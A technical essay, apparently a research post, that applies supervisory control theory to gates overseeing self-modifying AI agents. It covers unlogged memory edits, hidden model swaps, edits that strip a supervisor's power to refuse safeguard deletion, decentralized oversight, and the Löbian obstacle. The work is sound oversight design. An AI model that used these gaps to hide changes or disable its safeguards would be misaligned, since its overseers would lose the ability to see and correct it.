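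But N grows very quickly. The example has only eight states because its safeguards are interchangeable, so each state only has to include how many are present. If the three safeguards were all different, each state would have to include which ones were present, and there would be 16 states. With two models, twenty different safeguards give about 2.1 million states, and forty give about 2.2 trillion. Real harnesses also contain tools, memories and other rules, each of which multiplies the number again.

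If the plant consists of *m* components running side by side and the specification combines *n* separate requirements, the state space can be exponential in *m* + *n*. Gohari and Wonham (2000), in *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework*, show that a better algorithm is very unlikely to avoid this growth in general. *PSPACE-completeness of modular supervisory control problems* (2005) shows that deciding whether a supervisor exists for such a system is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

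Gohari and Wonham conclude that researchers should look for special cases whose structure makes them easier to solve. Interchangeable safeguards are one such case. With a hundred safeguards and two models, each state consists of a number from 0 to 100 and the name of a model, so there are 202 states.

Other methods avoid listing the states. In *Nonblocking and Safe Control of Discrete-Event Systems Modeled as Extended Finite Automata*, Ouedraogo, Kumar and colleagues (2011) describe the plant with variables and put a condition on each transition. Their algorithm strengthens the conditions on controllable transitions until the plant can no longer reach an unsafe or blocking state, and they prove that the result is maximally permissive. In the example, a deletion originally requires at least one safeguard, and the least restrictive supervisor raises this to at least three. This condition is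 easy for a person to read, and it would be the same for a hundred interchangeable safeguards with the same safety thresholds.

*A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (Claessen, Kilhamn and colleagues, 2017) adapts a method that engineers use to verify hardware and software. The algorithm starts from an unsafe state and searches backwards for ways to reach it. When it finds a controllable transition, it adds a condition that blocks it. When it finds an uncontrollable one, it treats the preceding state as unsafe too and continues the search from there. For finite models the result is again minimally restrictive, but the method covers only safety, not the nonblocking requirement.

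Symbolic methods like these can help a lot when the model has a regular structure, but they cannot remove the worst case. Someone also still has to write down the variables and how each edit changes them. For a free-text prompt, where an edit can be any string, writing this down may be harder than the computation. If the prompt can grow without limit, the model is no longer finite and the procedure may never stop.

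### Requirements without a least restrictive rule

Computer scientists study the same problem as a game between two players. At each step the supervisor chooses which events to permit, and the plant then chooses one of them. In a safety game, the supervisor wins if the play never enters an unsafe state. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz show in *Permissive strategies* that every safety game has a biggest winning strategy, one that allows everything any other winning strategy allows. That strategy is to stay inside the set of states from which the supervisor can win, which is the set X that the algorithm computes. They also prove the converse, that any game with a biggest winning strategy is essentially a safety game, meaning that one could relabel its states as safe and unsafe and get the same biggest strategy.

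Because of this, most requirements that something must eventually happen have no least restrictive supervisor. Suppose an agent is missing one safeguard and can do only two things: finish a task (*t*), which leaves it as it is, or restore the safeguard (*a*), which ends the example. The supervisor can refuse either, and the agent always takes some step the supervisor permits. The requirement is that the agent eventually restores the safeguard.

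For every number *n* there is a supervisor that permits at most *n* tasks and then refuses *t*, leaving only *a*. Each of these supervisors guarantees that the agent eventually restores the safeguard, but raising *n* always gives a supervisor that permits more. A least restrictive supervisor would have to permit everything that any of them permits, so it could never refuse *t*. The agent could then do tasks forever without restoring the safeguard.

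The proof for controllable languages fails here because a supervisor that enforces the union permits a run that no supervisor in the series permits. Each supervisor in the series permits only finitely many tasks in a row, but together they permit every finite number. A supervisor that permits every finite number also permits the endless run *ttt*…, since it can only act after finitely many events. *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems with Infinite Behavior* (Zhang and Cai, 2017) summarises the general theory, which Thistle and Wonham developed. A supervisor for infinite runs needs a form of controllability and a form of closure. The closure property requires that if the plant can produce an infinite run and all the run's finite beginnings are permitted, the run is permitted too. Unions preserve the controllability property but not the closure property.

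Nonblocking, by contrast, requires only that it always remain possible to restore the safeguard. A supervisor that always permits both *t* and *a* meets this requirement and is the least restrictive one that does. Schmuck and colleagues make the same comparison for games. A standard Büchi game, which requires the play to visit certain states infinitely often, generally has no maximally permissive strategy. One does exist if the supervisor only has to keep those states reachable and can rely on the plant to cooperate.

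Ehlers and colleagues use this difference to explain why two fields with similar problems have different aims. Reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science, constructs programs automatically from logical specifications, such as "every request is eventually granted". It usually looks for any program that meets the specification, whereas supervisory control looks for the least restrictive supervisor. One reason is that in reactive synthesis a maximally permissive program with finitely many states often doesn't exist. If the specification requires a signal to come on again and again, any finite-state program that meets it has a longest possible wait before the first signal, and a program that waits one step longer also meets the specification. Ehlers and colleagues nevertheless translate the basic supervisory control problem, including the nonblocking requirement, into a reactive synthesis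 problem that requires maximal permissiveness.

Unless an operator who needs the agent to restore its safeguards sets a deadline, they have to give up either the guarantee or a single best rule. "At most ten tasks before the agent restores the safeguard" is a safety specification, and the supervisor for *n* = 10 is the least restrictive one for it. But the original requirement doesn't favour ten over eleven, so the operator has to choose the number on other grounds. Zhang and Cai describe a more general version, in which the designer specifies both the least behaviour that the supervisor must permit and the most that it may permit. If a supervisor between these limits exists, the theory gives a way to construct one, but there may be many.

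Researchers have also changed what counts as most permissive. Bernet and colleagues ask only for a strategy that allows everything the winning strategies without memory allow, and show that one always exists for parity games, a broad class that includes Büchi games. They find it by adding counters that limit how often bad states can recur before a better one appears, which again turns an open-ended requirement into a safety specification. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) instead scores each strategy by the average number or weight of the transitions it blocks. A score can rank strategies whose permitted behaviours are incomparable, but someone has to decide how much each blocked transition counts.

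## What if the oversight layer cannot see every modification?

The proof that a least restrictive supervisor exists relies on the supervisor observing every event, but real oversight layers often miss some. An agent may write to its memory without leaving a log entry, or a provider may update a model without announcing it. The modeller therefore has to divide the events a second time, into observable events, which the supervisor detects when they happen, and unobservable events, which it doesn't.

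Whether an event is observable is independent of whether it is controllable. An oversight layer may see a change of model that it cannot refuse, and it may be able to block changes that it cannot see. For example, the operator can prevent an agent from editing its memory by making the memory read-only, even though the oversight layer may have no record of the edits the agent makes when the memory is writable.

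### Histories that look alike

The theory describes this limited view with a projection P, which erases the unobservable events from a sequence and keeps the others in order. If the provider's replacement of the model, *w*, is unobservable, then P(*dwa*) = *da*. The supervisor receives only P(*s*) instead of *s*, so it has to make the same decision after any two sequences with the same projection.

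Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues (1988), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations*, and Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, worked out what such a supervisor can achieve. A prefix-closed language K is observable if the following holds for any two sequences *s* and *s*′ in K that look alike, and any controllable event *e*:

if *se* is in K and the plant can produce *e* after *s*′, then *s*′*e* is in K.

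K is observable if achieving it never requires the supervisor to permit an event after one history and refuse it after another that looks the same. For a nonempty, prefix-closed K inside L, a supervisor that achieves exactly K exists if and only if K is controllable and observable.

The proof extends the one for full observation. If a supervisor achieves K and permits *e* after *s*, it also permits *e* after *s*′, so K must contain *s*′*e* whenever the plant can produce it. Conversely, let the supervisor permit a controllable event if adding it to at least one sequence in K that matches the observations gives another sequence in K. Because K is observable, the same then holds for every matching sequence. Uncontrollable events cannot lead out of K because K is controllable.

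Checking the condition takes little computation. Schmidt's *ECE641 L6 handout*, from a university course, gives a test that takes on the order of *n*²*m* steps for a specification with *n* states and a plant with *m*.

Hiding an event does not always require a more restrictive supervisor. In the eight-state example, the least restrictive supervisor permits a deletion only when all three safeguards are present, whichever model is running. Its decisions do not depend on whether *w* has occurred, so it works just as well if the provider replaces the model in secret.

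### Two best rules and no least restrictive one

A hidden event does cost something when the right decision depends on it. Take an agent with two possible changes, each of which can happen once:

- *m* is a memory edit that leaves no log entry. The oversight layer can block it by making the memory read-only, but cannot see whether it has happened.
- *g* grants the agent wider permissions. The oversight layer can both see it and refuse it.

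Suppose the agent copies its memory into its instructions only once, when it is granted new permissions. A memory edit made before the grant then affects how the agent uses those permissions, which the operator considers unsafe. The edit and the grant are each safe alone, and an edit made after the grant is also safe.

The plant can produce five sequences: ε, *m*, *g*, *mg* and *gm*. The specification K contains all of them except *mg*. If a log recorded edits to the agent's memory, a supervisor could achieve K exactly by permitting both events at the start and refusing the grant after an edit. Without the log, ε and *m* look the same to the supervisor. K permits *g* after ε but not after *m*, so K is not observable.

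Two supervisors are still correct. No-grant permits the edit and always refuses the grant, so its language is {ε, *m*}. Grant-first keeps the memory read-only until the grant has happened, so its language is {ε, *g*, *gm*}.

No-grant and Grant-first are each maximal, meaning that no correct supervisor permits everything it permits and something more. No-grant could add only the grant at the start, and Grant-first could add only the edit at the start. Either addition would make *mg* possible. A least restrictive supervisor would have to permit everything that either of them permits, which would also make *mg* possible, so none exists. The specification doesn't determine which supervisor to use, so the operator has to decide whether the agent needs its memory or its permissions more.

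The argument from unions fails here because the union of two observable languages may not be observable. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, trace this to the definition of observability, which compares only sequences inside the language under test. The language of Grant-first doesn't contain *m*, so the test never compares ε with *m*. The union contains both sequences, so the test compares them and the conflict appears.

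Now suppose the oversight layer cannot block the memory edit either. When the agent asks for wider permissions, the supervisor cannot rule out that the edit has already happened. Every correct supervisor must therefore always refuse the grant, even if the agent never edits its memory. Logging an event can help even when the supervisor cannot block it. If memory edits were logged, the supervisor could permit the grant until an edit appeared.

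This last case again has a least restrictive supervisor, No-grant. More generally, the problem has a single best solution if the supervisor can observe every event it can refuse, as *On Maximal Permissiveness in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems* (Yin and Lafortune, 2016) notes.

A gate that reviews edits one at a time meets this condition automatically, because the agent has to submit an edit before the gate can refuse it. Coarser controls may not meet it, because making a memory writable, opening network access or switching on continued training each permits a whole class of changes, often without recording which ones the agent makes. If the operator can send those changes through the gate one by one, a least restrictive rule exists again, provided any correct rule does. Doing this is probably more useful than any of the mathematical remedies below, at least where the changes are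 few enough to review.

### Choosing a rule when the events stay hidden

Where more logging is impossible, one remedy is to replace observability with a stronger property that unions do preserve. The oldest such property is normality. A language is normal if, whenever it contains a sequence, it also contains every sequence of the plant that looks the same to the supervisor. Any specification has a largest sublanguage that is both normal and controllable, and if this sublanguage is not empty, some supervisor achieves it.

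In the example, the oversight layer cannot tell ε from *m*, or tell *g*, *gm* and *mg* apart. Since *mg* is unsafe, a normal language has to leave out all three sequences that contain the grant, which gives No-grant.

A serious drawback of normality is that the supervisor can never refuse an event it cannot see. Suppose the memory edit *m* were unsafe by itself. A supervisor could solve this by keeping the memory read-only permanently and permitting the grant. But a normal language that contains ε must also contain *m*, because the supervisor cannot tell them apart, so the largest normal sublanguage is empty.

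Cai and colleagues designed relative observability to avoid this. Their test compares each permitted sequence with every sequence that looks the same to the supervisor in a fixed reference language C, which contains the specification. These include sequences that the supervisor would prevent. Every candidate language faces the same comparisons, so a union of languages that pass also passes, and there is a largest sublanguage that passes. It is at least as large as the largest normal sublanguage. Cai and colleagues suggest using the behaviour that the least restrictive supervisor would permit if it could see everything as C.

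If the edit is unsafe by itself, that reference doesn't contain *m*, so the method correctly permits the grant and refuses the edit. But in the original example, the reference does contain *m*. Grant-first then fails the test because it permits *g* after ε and *mg* is unsafe. It fails even though it never allows *m* before the grant. The method returns No-grant, as normality does. An operator who cared mainly about the permissions would get the wrong one of the two maximal rules.

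The worst-case running time of their algorithm is exponential in the product of the numbers of states in the plant and the specification. It can grow even faster if the specification must first be expanded to separate states with different possible histories. The algorithm may be much faster in practice. They report reasonably fast results for automata with around a thousand states in an example about automated guided vehicles.

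Yin and Lafortune instead let the operator start from a supervisor that is already correct. Their algorithm tests whether that supervisor is maximal and, if it isn't, constructs one that permits strictly more. The operator can therefore decide first what the agent must be able to do, then look for extra freedom. If the initial supervisor permits the grant and keeps the memory permanently read-only, the algorithm would find that the memory can safely become writable after the grant, and return Grant-first. It would never return a supervisor that forbids the grant in order to allow the memory edit.

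The method first builds a structure that contains every correct supervisor. Each state of this structure is the set of states the plant may be in, given the observations and decisions so far. At each set the operator's supervisor can encounter, the algorithm tries to replace the current decision with one that permits more events. Permitting more events can add uncertainty, because more hidden events may have happened, and the supervisor may then have to refuse something later that it used to permit. The algorithm accepts a replacement only if the supervisor can still permit everything it permitted before. If no decision has an acceptable replacement, the supervisor is maximal.

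This takes on the order of 2^(2*n* + 2*c*) steps in the worst case, for a plant with *n* states and *c* controllable events. With 20 states and five controllable events, that is about 10¹⁵ steps. The enlarged supervisor may also need more memory. In Yin and Lafortune's example, permitting an extra hidden event at the start means that two different observations leave the plant in the same set of possible states. The enlarged supervisor still has to remember which observation it made, because the original supervisor permitted different events after each. An operator can repeat the enlargement, but Yin and Lafortune leave open whether this always reaches a maximal supervisor after finitely many rounds. The algorithm covers only safety, not the nonblocking requirement.

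Older methods for finding a maximal supervisor are mostly greedy, in that they permit as many events as possible at each step. This can be a poor strategy, because permitting the memory edit at the start rules out the grant and everything that might have followed it. These methods do guarantee a maximal supervisor, which researchers in this area often call "maximally permissive", meaning only that no correct supervisor permits strictly more. There may be many such supervisors, so two operators who each compute one for the same agent may get different rules.

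Letting the supervisor force events does not restore a single best rule. Tong and Cai study supervisors that act only by forcing and see only some events. Such a supervisor must make the same forcing decision after all histories that look alike to it. Tong and Cai give an exact condition for when a specification is achievable, and show that two specifications can each meet this condition while their union fails it.

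### Several oversight layers with partial views

In a large deployment, one team may run the agent's memory store and another its permission system. Each system could act as a supervisor that observes and controls only its own events. Suppose the memory store can observe and refuse *m*, and the permission system can observe and refuse *g*. Together they observe every event, but they cannot achieve K without communicating.

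The permission system cannot detect whether an edit has happened, so it can permit the grant only if the memory store always blocks the edit beforehand. The memory store cannot detect the grant, so it cannot start allowing edits afterwards. That leaves No-grant, or a version of Grant-first that keeps the memory read-only for ever. The two systems could achieve K exactly if the memory store sent a message after each edit and the message always arrived before the permission system decided. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (Komenda and Masopust, 2015) studies how to compute rules for supervisors that communicate.

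Without communication, the result depends on how the separate decisions combine. In the most studied arrangement, any supervisor that controls an event can veto it. The counterpart of observability is then coobservability, which requires that whenever an event would break the specification, at least one supervisor that controls the event can tell this from its own observations. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) reaches a similar condition for the simpler task of recognising whether a sequence is legal, namely that at least one observer can always tell.

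*Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) reports that coobservability can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the plant, but that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the number of supervisors. Unions do not preserve coobservability, so there is generally no least restrictive arrangement. In *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016) extend their fixed-reference idea to several supervisors, which again gives a largest solution but requires a stricter condition.

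Other versions of the problem have no algorithm. Lamouchi and Thistle showed in 2000 that designing several supervisors with partial views is undecidable for specifications about infinite runs. Tripakis proved in 2004 that a simpler-looking problem is also undecidable: whether any function of two observers' complete records can determine if the sequence of events satisfied the specification. The difficulty is that the records don't show how the two observers' events interleave. *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (2022) extends the undecidability to control when the supervisors' outputs may be combined in any way.

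Yin's result is stronger. Each of two supervisors sends a single bit, and the event goes ahead exactly when the bits differ. No algorithm can decide in general whether two such supervisors can achieve a given specification. The proof uses a known undecidable problem, which asks whether a set of rewriting rules can turn one word into another. Yin constructs a plant with these runs:

- For every word, there is a run in which both supervisors observe that word, and the specification requires equal bits.
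- For every pair of words one rewriting step apart, there is a run in which each supervisor observes one of the two, and the specification again requires equal bits.
- In a single further run, one supervisor observes the starting word and the other observes the target, and the specification requires different bits.

Suitable bits exist exactly when no chain of rewriting steps leads from the starting word to the target.

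Few operators would want to combine two oversight layers in this way, and the problem stays decidable for a veto. A veto is also safer because adding a supervisor to a correct set can only remove permitted sequences, which can't break a safety specification. Undecidability rules out a general method for determining whether the supervisors could permit all of K and nothing more. An operator can still find a correct arrangement if one exists, because refusing everything is then also correct.

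### Which parts of an agent are hidden?

Tallam argues that self-modification becomes dangerous when it reaches deeper than its overseers can observe. Tallam considers the deepest of the five layers in *Layered Mutability* the most important and the hardest to inspect.

Part of this has a mathematical form. Tallam defines an agent's total drift as a weighted sum of the changes in its five layers, and its observed drift as the change in whatever the overseers can see. The problem arises when total drift grows much faster than observed drift. Tallam also gives each layer a governance load,

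*μc*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + *ε*),

where *μ* is how often the layer changes, *c* how strongly it affects behaviour, *r* how reversible its changes are and *o* how observable they are. Here *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The load comes to 0.90 for weights, 0.61 for memory and 0.02 for the self-description.

Tallam chose the values behind these figures for illustration and did not measure them. The paper proves no theorems, and Tallam describes the framework as "descriptive rather than formally mathematical". The formulas make the worry precise, but the claim that present agents are in this position rests on argument and two small experiments.

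The experiment with the restored self-description was one of them. In the other, Tallam compared 240 responses from two small models by different providers, and again the models did not return to their original behaviour after the description was restored. But the models also had 50 unrelated questions and answers in memory by then, and no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory. Tallam acknowledges that the remaining difference could be a lasting effect of the edit or an effect of the extra text in the models' input.

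Tallam also uses "observable" more broadly than control theory does. In control theory, an event is observable if the supervisor registers that it happened. A training system that reports every weight update makes those updates observable in this sense, even if nobody can tell what they did to the model. Determining the effect of a visible edit is a separate problem that logging does not solve.

Depth also matters less in the formal theory than in Tallam's argument. Hiding a modification matters when it makes two histories that require different decisions look alike. In the eight-state example, secretly replacing the model changes the deepest layer, but hiding that change does not affect the least restrictive rule. The unlogged memory edit is shallower, yet hiding it means that no least restrictive rule exists.

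An operator can often keep the safety guarantee when the oversight layer cannot see every modification, usually by permitting less. No-grant, for example, is safe without seeing the memory because it refuses the one event that a hidden edit could make dangerous. Tallam's conclusion that overseers cannot safely govern a self-modifying agent through layers shallower than the ones that drive its behaviour is therefore too strong as a general claim. But if a hidden change is unsafe by itself and the oversight layer cannot block it, no supervisor is correct. This is a good reason to block all weight changes by default unless each one has to pass through the gate.

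Tallam also argues that closely monitoring one layer will push changes into less monitored layers, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. Neither experiment tests this. A supervisor's guarantee would still hold if the model includes the hidden routes, because the guarantee covers every sequence in the model, however unlikely.

Where direct inspection fails, Tallam recommends testing the agent's behaviour repeatedly and comparing the results with a baseline. This may well catch hidden changes that a log would miss, but it does not make them observable in the formal sense, because under the projection the supervisor either always registers a given event or never does. If the tests miss even a few weight changes, some histories with a change still look the same as histories without one, so the supervisor has to treat them alike.

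## What if a modification changes the oversight layer's powers or the system it was designed for?

So far, the supervisor has had a fixed list of events it can refuse, and the plant has followed the same rules throughout. Self-modification can change both. One edit might give an agent direct write access to the file that holds its safeguards, letting it delete them without going through the gate. Another might install a tool that nobody anticipated when the operator computed the rule. Pu and colleagues warn that changes to an agent's self-improvement procedure may invalidate earlier checks, and that oversight may weaken if the changes reach the auditing or rollback procedures. How much of the theory still applies depends mostly on what the modeller knows in advance.

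### Configurations the modeller can list

If the modeller can list every configuration and how the agent behaves in it, the theory applies unchanged, with the configuration as part of the state, though the formal model becomes larger. The eight-state example already works this way, since *w* changes the system under supervision and every state includes the name of the model. If the agent may install a tool, the modeller adds a component to the state for it and includes the events it makes possible.

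Control engineers face a similar problem when parts break. *A discussion of fault-tolerant supervisory control in terms of formal languages* (Moor, 2016) calls a system fault-tolerant if it keeps functioning after a fault. *Limited Lookahead Policies for Robust Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Boroomand, 2013) gives the example of a simplified propulsion system from the Cassini spacecraft, in which either of two valves may stick closed. If at most one valve fails, there are three possible models of the system, and the goal can differ between them. Before a failure, the spacecraft should be able to fire one engine and perhaps switch to the other, but after a failure it only has to be able to produce thrust. An operator could likewise ask less of an agent after an emergency change to a weaker model.

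### Edits that take away the power to refuse

An event *k*, added to the eight-state example, gives the agent write access to its own safeguards, so after *k* the supervisor can no longer refuse a deletion. The supervisor can refuse *k* itself, and *k* can happen only once. Each state also records whether *k* has happened, which makes sixteen states, ten of them safe.

The only change needed in the definition of a controllable language is that the set of events the supervisor cannot refuse, Σᵤ(*s*), now depends on the sequence *s* that has already occurred. K is then controllable if, for every *s* in K̄ and every *u* in Σᵤ(*s*), the sequence *su* is in K̄ whenever the plant can produce it.

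A union of controllable languages is still controllable, so there is still a largest controllable language inside K. The earlier proof carries over with Σᵤ(*s*) in place of Σᵤ, because Σᵤ(*s*) depends only on what has happened and is the same for every language in the union. The proof could fail if the supervisor's powers depended on the rule it was following, for example if an operator switched off any gate that refused too many edits.

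Renaming events gives the same result without a new definition. A deletion is *d* if it happens before *k* and *d*′ if it happens after, where *d* is controllable and *d*′ is uncontrollable. The division between controllable and uncontrollable events is then fixed, so Ramadge and Wonham's theorem applies unchanged. The supervisor gains no information from the new names, because the history already shows whether *k* has happened.

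The algorithm then starts with the ten safe states. Its first round removes (1,S) before and after *k*, and (2,W) after *k*, where a deletion that the supervisor cannot refuse leads to (1,W). The second round removes (2,S) and (3,W) after *k*, and the third removes (3,S) after *k*. This leaves only the four states from the original solution, all before *k*. The least restrictive supervisor therefore refuses *k* everywhere, even when all three safeguards are in place. A next-state check would accept *k* at (3,S), since *k* itself deletes nothing.

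If *k* takes away only the supervisor's power to refuse added safeguards, the algorithm removes only (1,S) both before and after *k*, because adding a safeguard never makes this agent unsafe. The supervisor can permit *k* in all four original states, and it loses nothing by doing so because it never refused an added safeguard.

In an intermediate case, *k* makes only the next deletion unrefusable. The supervisor can then permit *k* when three safeguards are present, since one deletion leaves two, but has to refuse it when two are present.

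An operator therefore doesn't need a separate rule against changing the oversight layer. The specification already implies one where the power to refuse matters for safety, and a blanket ban would also forbid harmless edits to the layer. But the modeller has to know how each edit affects the supervisor's powers. When unsure, they should assume the edit removes those powers, for the same reason that "uncontrollable" is the safer label for an event.

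### When nobody knows the next configuration

Sometimes the modeller can list the possible next configurations but can't say which one will occur. Lin posed this problem for supervisory control in 1993. A robust supervisor has to keep every candidate system within its specification without knowing which one it is controlling.

If the supervisor observes every event, the modeller can merge the candidates into one plant that produces every sequence any of them can produce. A sequence is then acceptable only if it is safe in every candidate that can produce it. The usual algorithm computes the least restrictive robust supervisor for safety from this merged plant.

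Suppose the provider will replace the strong model with an untested one that may need one, two or three safeguards. A robust supervisor has to refuse every deletion from the start, because the replacement could happen at any time and the new model might need all three. If even one possible replacement needed four safeguards, no correct supervisor would exist, since the harness holds only three.

Lin also considered adaptive supervision, in which the supervisor drops candidates as its observations rule them out. If a reliable test after the replacement showed that the new model needed only one safeguard, the supervisor could then permit deletions. Before the replacement, it would have to be as strict as the robust supervisor. Both approaches assume that the real system is among the candidates.

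Limited lookahead, which Chung, Lafortune and Lin proposed in 1992, needs less knowledge in advance. Boroomand combines it with robust supervision. After each event, the supervisor builds a tree of everything the plant could do in the next N events and removes the branches that break the specification. It then computes the largest controllable part of what remains and uses this to make only its next decision. If the agent installs a new tool, the modeller can add the tool's events before the supervisor builds its next tree.

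The supervisor also needs a policy for branches that reach the edge of the tree, because the tree doesn't cover what happens after that. An optimistic supervisor treats these branches as safe. With N = 1, this is the next-state check, which lets the agent reach an unsafe state by *ddw*. A conservative supervisor treats these branches as unsafe, which keeps the agent safe but may forbid more than necessary.

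In the eight-state example, a conservative supervisor with N = 2 refuses every deletion while the strong model is running, because *dw* reaches the edge of the tree. With N = 3, the tree shows that the supervisor could refuse any further deletion after *dw*, and the supervisor's decisions match those of the least restrictive supervisor.

Boroomand gives a condition under which some finite N is enough, but also shows that the required N can be unbounded. This would happen here if the model included an uncontrollable event that could repeat for ever, such as a message from a user. A long enough run of messages would reach the edge of any tree, so the conservative supervisor would treat nothing as safe. Boroomand's remedy lets the supervisor use the plant's states as well as its events. The supervisor could then detect that a message leaves the agent's state unchanged.

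Lookahead still requires a correct model of the next N events. An operator who doubts the model can ask how wrong it could be before the guarantee failed. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) represents errors in the model as extra transitions and looks for the largest sets of them under which the supervised system remains safe. The paper's smallest example, a machine that feeds a buffer with room for one part, has 2¹⁰¹ possible sets of extra transitions. Most of these make no physical sense, so the paper uses a language model to propose plausible faults. An exhaustive check of the 18 it proposed showed that the system stayed safe with 15 of them present together.

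One fault it did not tolerate was a failed unloading. The supervisor counted the part as gone and let in another, and the buffer overflowed. A supervisor that counts safeguards could fail in the same way. If *a* fails at (2,S) and nobody notices, the supervisor counts three safeguards and permits another deletion. That leaves the agent at (1,S), where a change of model makes it unsafe. Real repairs can be incomplete, as in Tallam's experiment, so this is probably one of the first faults to check. The method gives an exact answer for the faults on the list, but no assurance about any that the language model left out.

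### Replacing a supervisor while the agent runs

Once the operator knows the new configuration, they can compute a new supervisor for it. But a supervisor that is correct from the starting state may not be correct from the state the agent is in when the operator installs it.

Suppose the agent is at (2,S), which the original supervisor permits. The provider then adds the third model, V, which needs all three safeguards. The new supervisor would never have let the agent reach (2,S), and installing it now can't guarantee safety, because the provider could change the model twice before the agent restores the third safeguard. The operator can safely install a new supervisor only when the agent's current state is in the set X that the algorithm computes for the new plant.

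The operator therefore also needs a rule for the transition. The old supervisor should stop permitting deletions as soon as the provider announces V, and the new one should take over when the agent has three safeguards. This works only if the provider waits until the agent has them, and if either the oversight layer can force *a* or the agent restores the safeguard on its own.

Nahabedian and colleagues studied the general problem of updating a controller while it is running. Their method computes a controller for the transition, which brings the system to a point where the new specification can safely take effect. The method works only if such a point is reachable and models of both the old and the new situation are available by the time the update begins.

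### Can a verifier approve its own successor?

In all these cases, the operator changes the supervisor. An agent might also propose changes to the procedure that checks its self-modifications. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design that permits this if the machine first proves that the change is worthwhile.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, restate the design. The machine runs a problem solver alongside a proof searcher, whose axioms describe the machine's hardware, environment, initial state and rewards. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now gives a higher expected reward than continuing to search. When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace almost all of its software, including the proof searcher and the text of the axioms.

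Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite made this way is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent and can express the reward. Waiting for a better rewrite would give a lower expected reward, because the proof already compares the rewrite with continued searching. The theorem doesn't establish how often the machine will find a proof. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a gate that requires proofs in a fixed sound system accepts only improvements, but it must also reject some improvements.

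Yudkowsky and Herreshoff identified a more specific difficulty in 2013, which they called the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive it for a simple design. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component can suggest another action, with a proof in a formal theory T that the action is acceptable, meaning at least as good in expectation as the default. The agent takes the suggested action only if it verifies the proof.

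Now suppose that the suggested action is to install a successor with the same design and the same theory T.

1. The successor will take its own default action or an action that T proves acceptable.
2. The present agent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs a general principle, "if T proves that an action is acceptable, then it is acceptable". It has to prove this principle in T.
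3. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T already proves φ.
4. So if T proved the principle, it would prove that every action is acceptable, including harmful ones.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "φ is false" to T produces a contradiction only if T proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

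If T is standard set theory, which is generally assumed to be consistent, the agent can't prove the principle. So it can't use this argument to approve a successor that works exactly as it does, even though that change looks obviously safe.

Giving the agent the principle as an axiom is worse. In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't mind when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later, so waiting is fine. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

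Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines meet the obstacle in two places. First, a machine can't prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same theory. Second, it has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than continuing to run its present verifier. If that verifier were inconsistent, it might accept anything, including by luck the best possible policy, and the machine can't prove that this won't happen. This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers only rewrites for which the machine finds a proof.

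### Ways around the obstacle

One way around it is to let each successor use a weaker theory. T₀ is set theory, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on, but after seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and the rewriting has to stop.

Fallenstein found a more useful sequence, in which each theory trusts the next and the series never ends. The trust covers only statements that some computable property holds at every time, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". "Someone eventually presses the button" doesn't have this form. Safety specifications do if a program can check each finite sequence, so an agent that had to prove only its successors' safety could approve an endless series of them. Fallenstein and Soares sketch an extension to agents that maximise reward, provided later rewards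 count for less and less, but they consider finding a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

Some replies question what the theorem means for agents. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* proposes that any claim that a logic is sound should include a mapping from the logic's statements to what they are about. A reader objected that our attitude to an agent doesn't make it more capable, and asked what would change in the agent's design. This objection seems fair, because a verifier that accepts or rejects proofs can't approve anything new unless its acceptance rule changes.

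An operator can also have the verifier prove only that its successor accepts no edit without a valid proof in T and holds its own successors to the same rule. This is weaker than proving that everything the successor does will be safe. It is a fact about the successor's code, and proving it does not require proving in T that T is sound. The operator, who already believes that what T proves is true, can then conclude that every accepted edit is safe. However, the agent can never move to a better theory.

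A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on this problem, takes a similar view. The commenter thinks the obstacle matters for aligning an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but would be more excited about research that assumes a "fixed meta level" and lets the AI become very powerful below it. This seems the better choice for an oversight layer, since a gate that the agent cannot edit never has to approve its own replacement.

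### A part that the agent cannot write to

Zhang and colleagues argue that the fixed part has to be outside the program. They study programs that contain a complete description of themselves and use it to simulate, evaluate and rewrite their own code. Their main theorem is that such a program can turn into any other program in finitely many steps and remain a working self-modifier until the last step.

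The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries every possible string as stored data. Eventually the program stores the text of the target program, and in one last step it becomes that program. It can even replace the code that modifies it by storing the new version as data, handing control to it, and then overwriting the old version.

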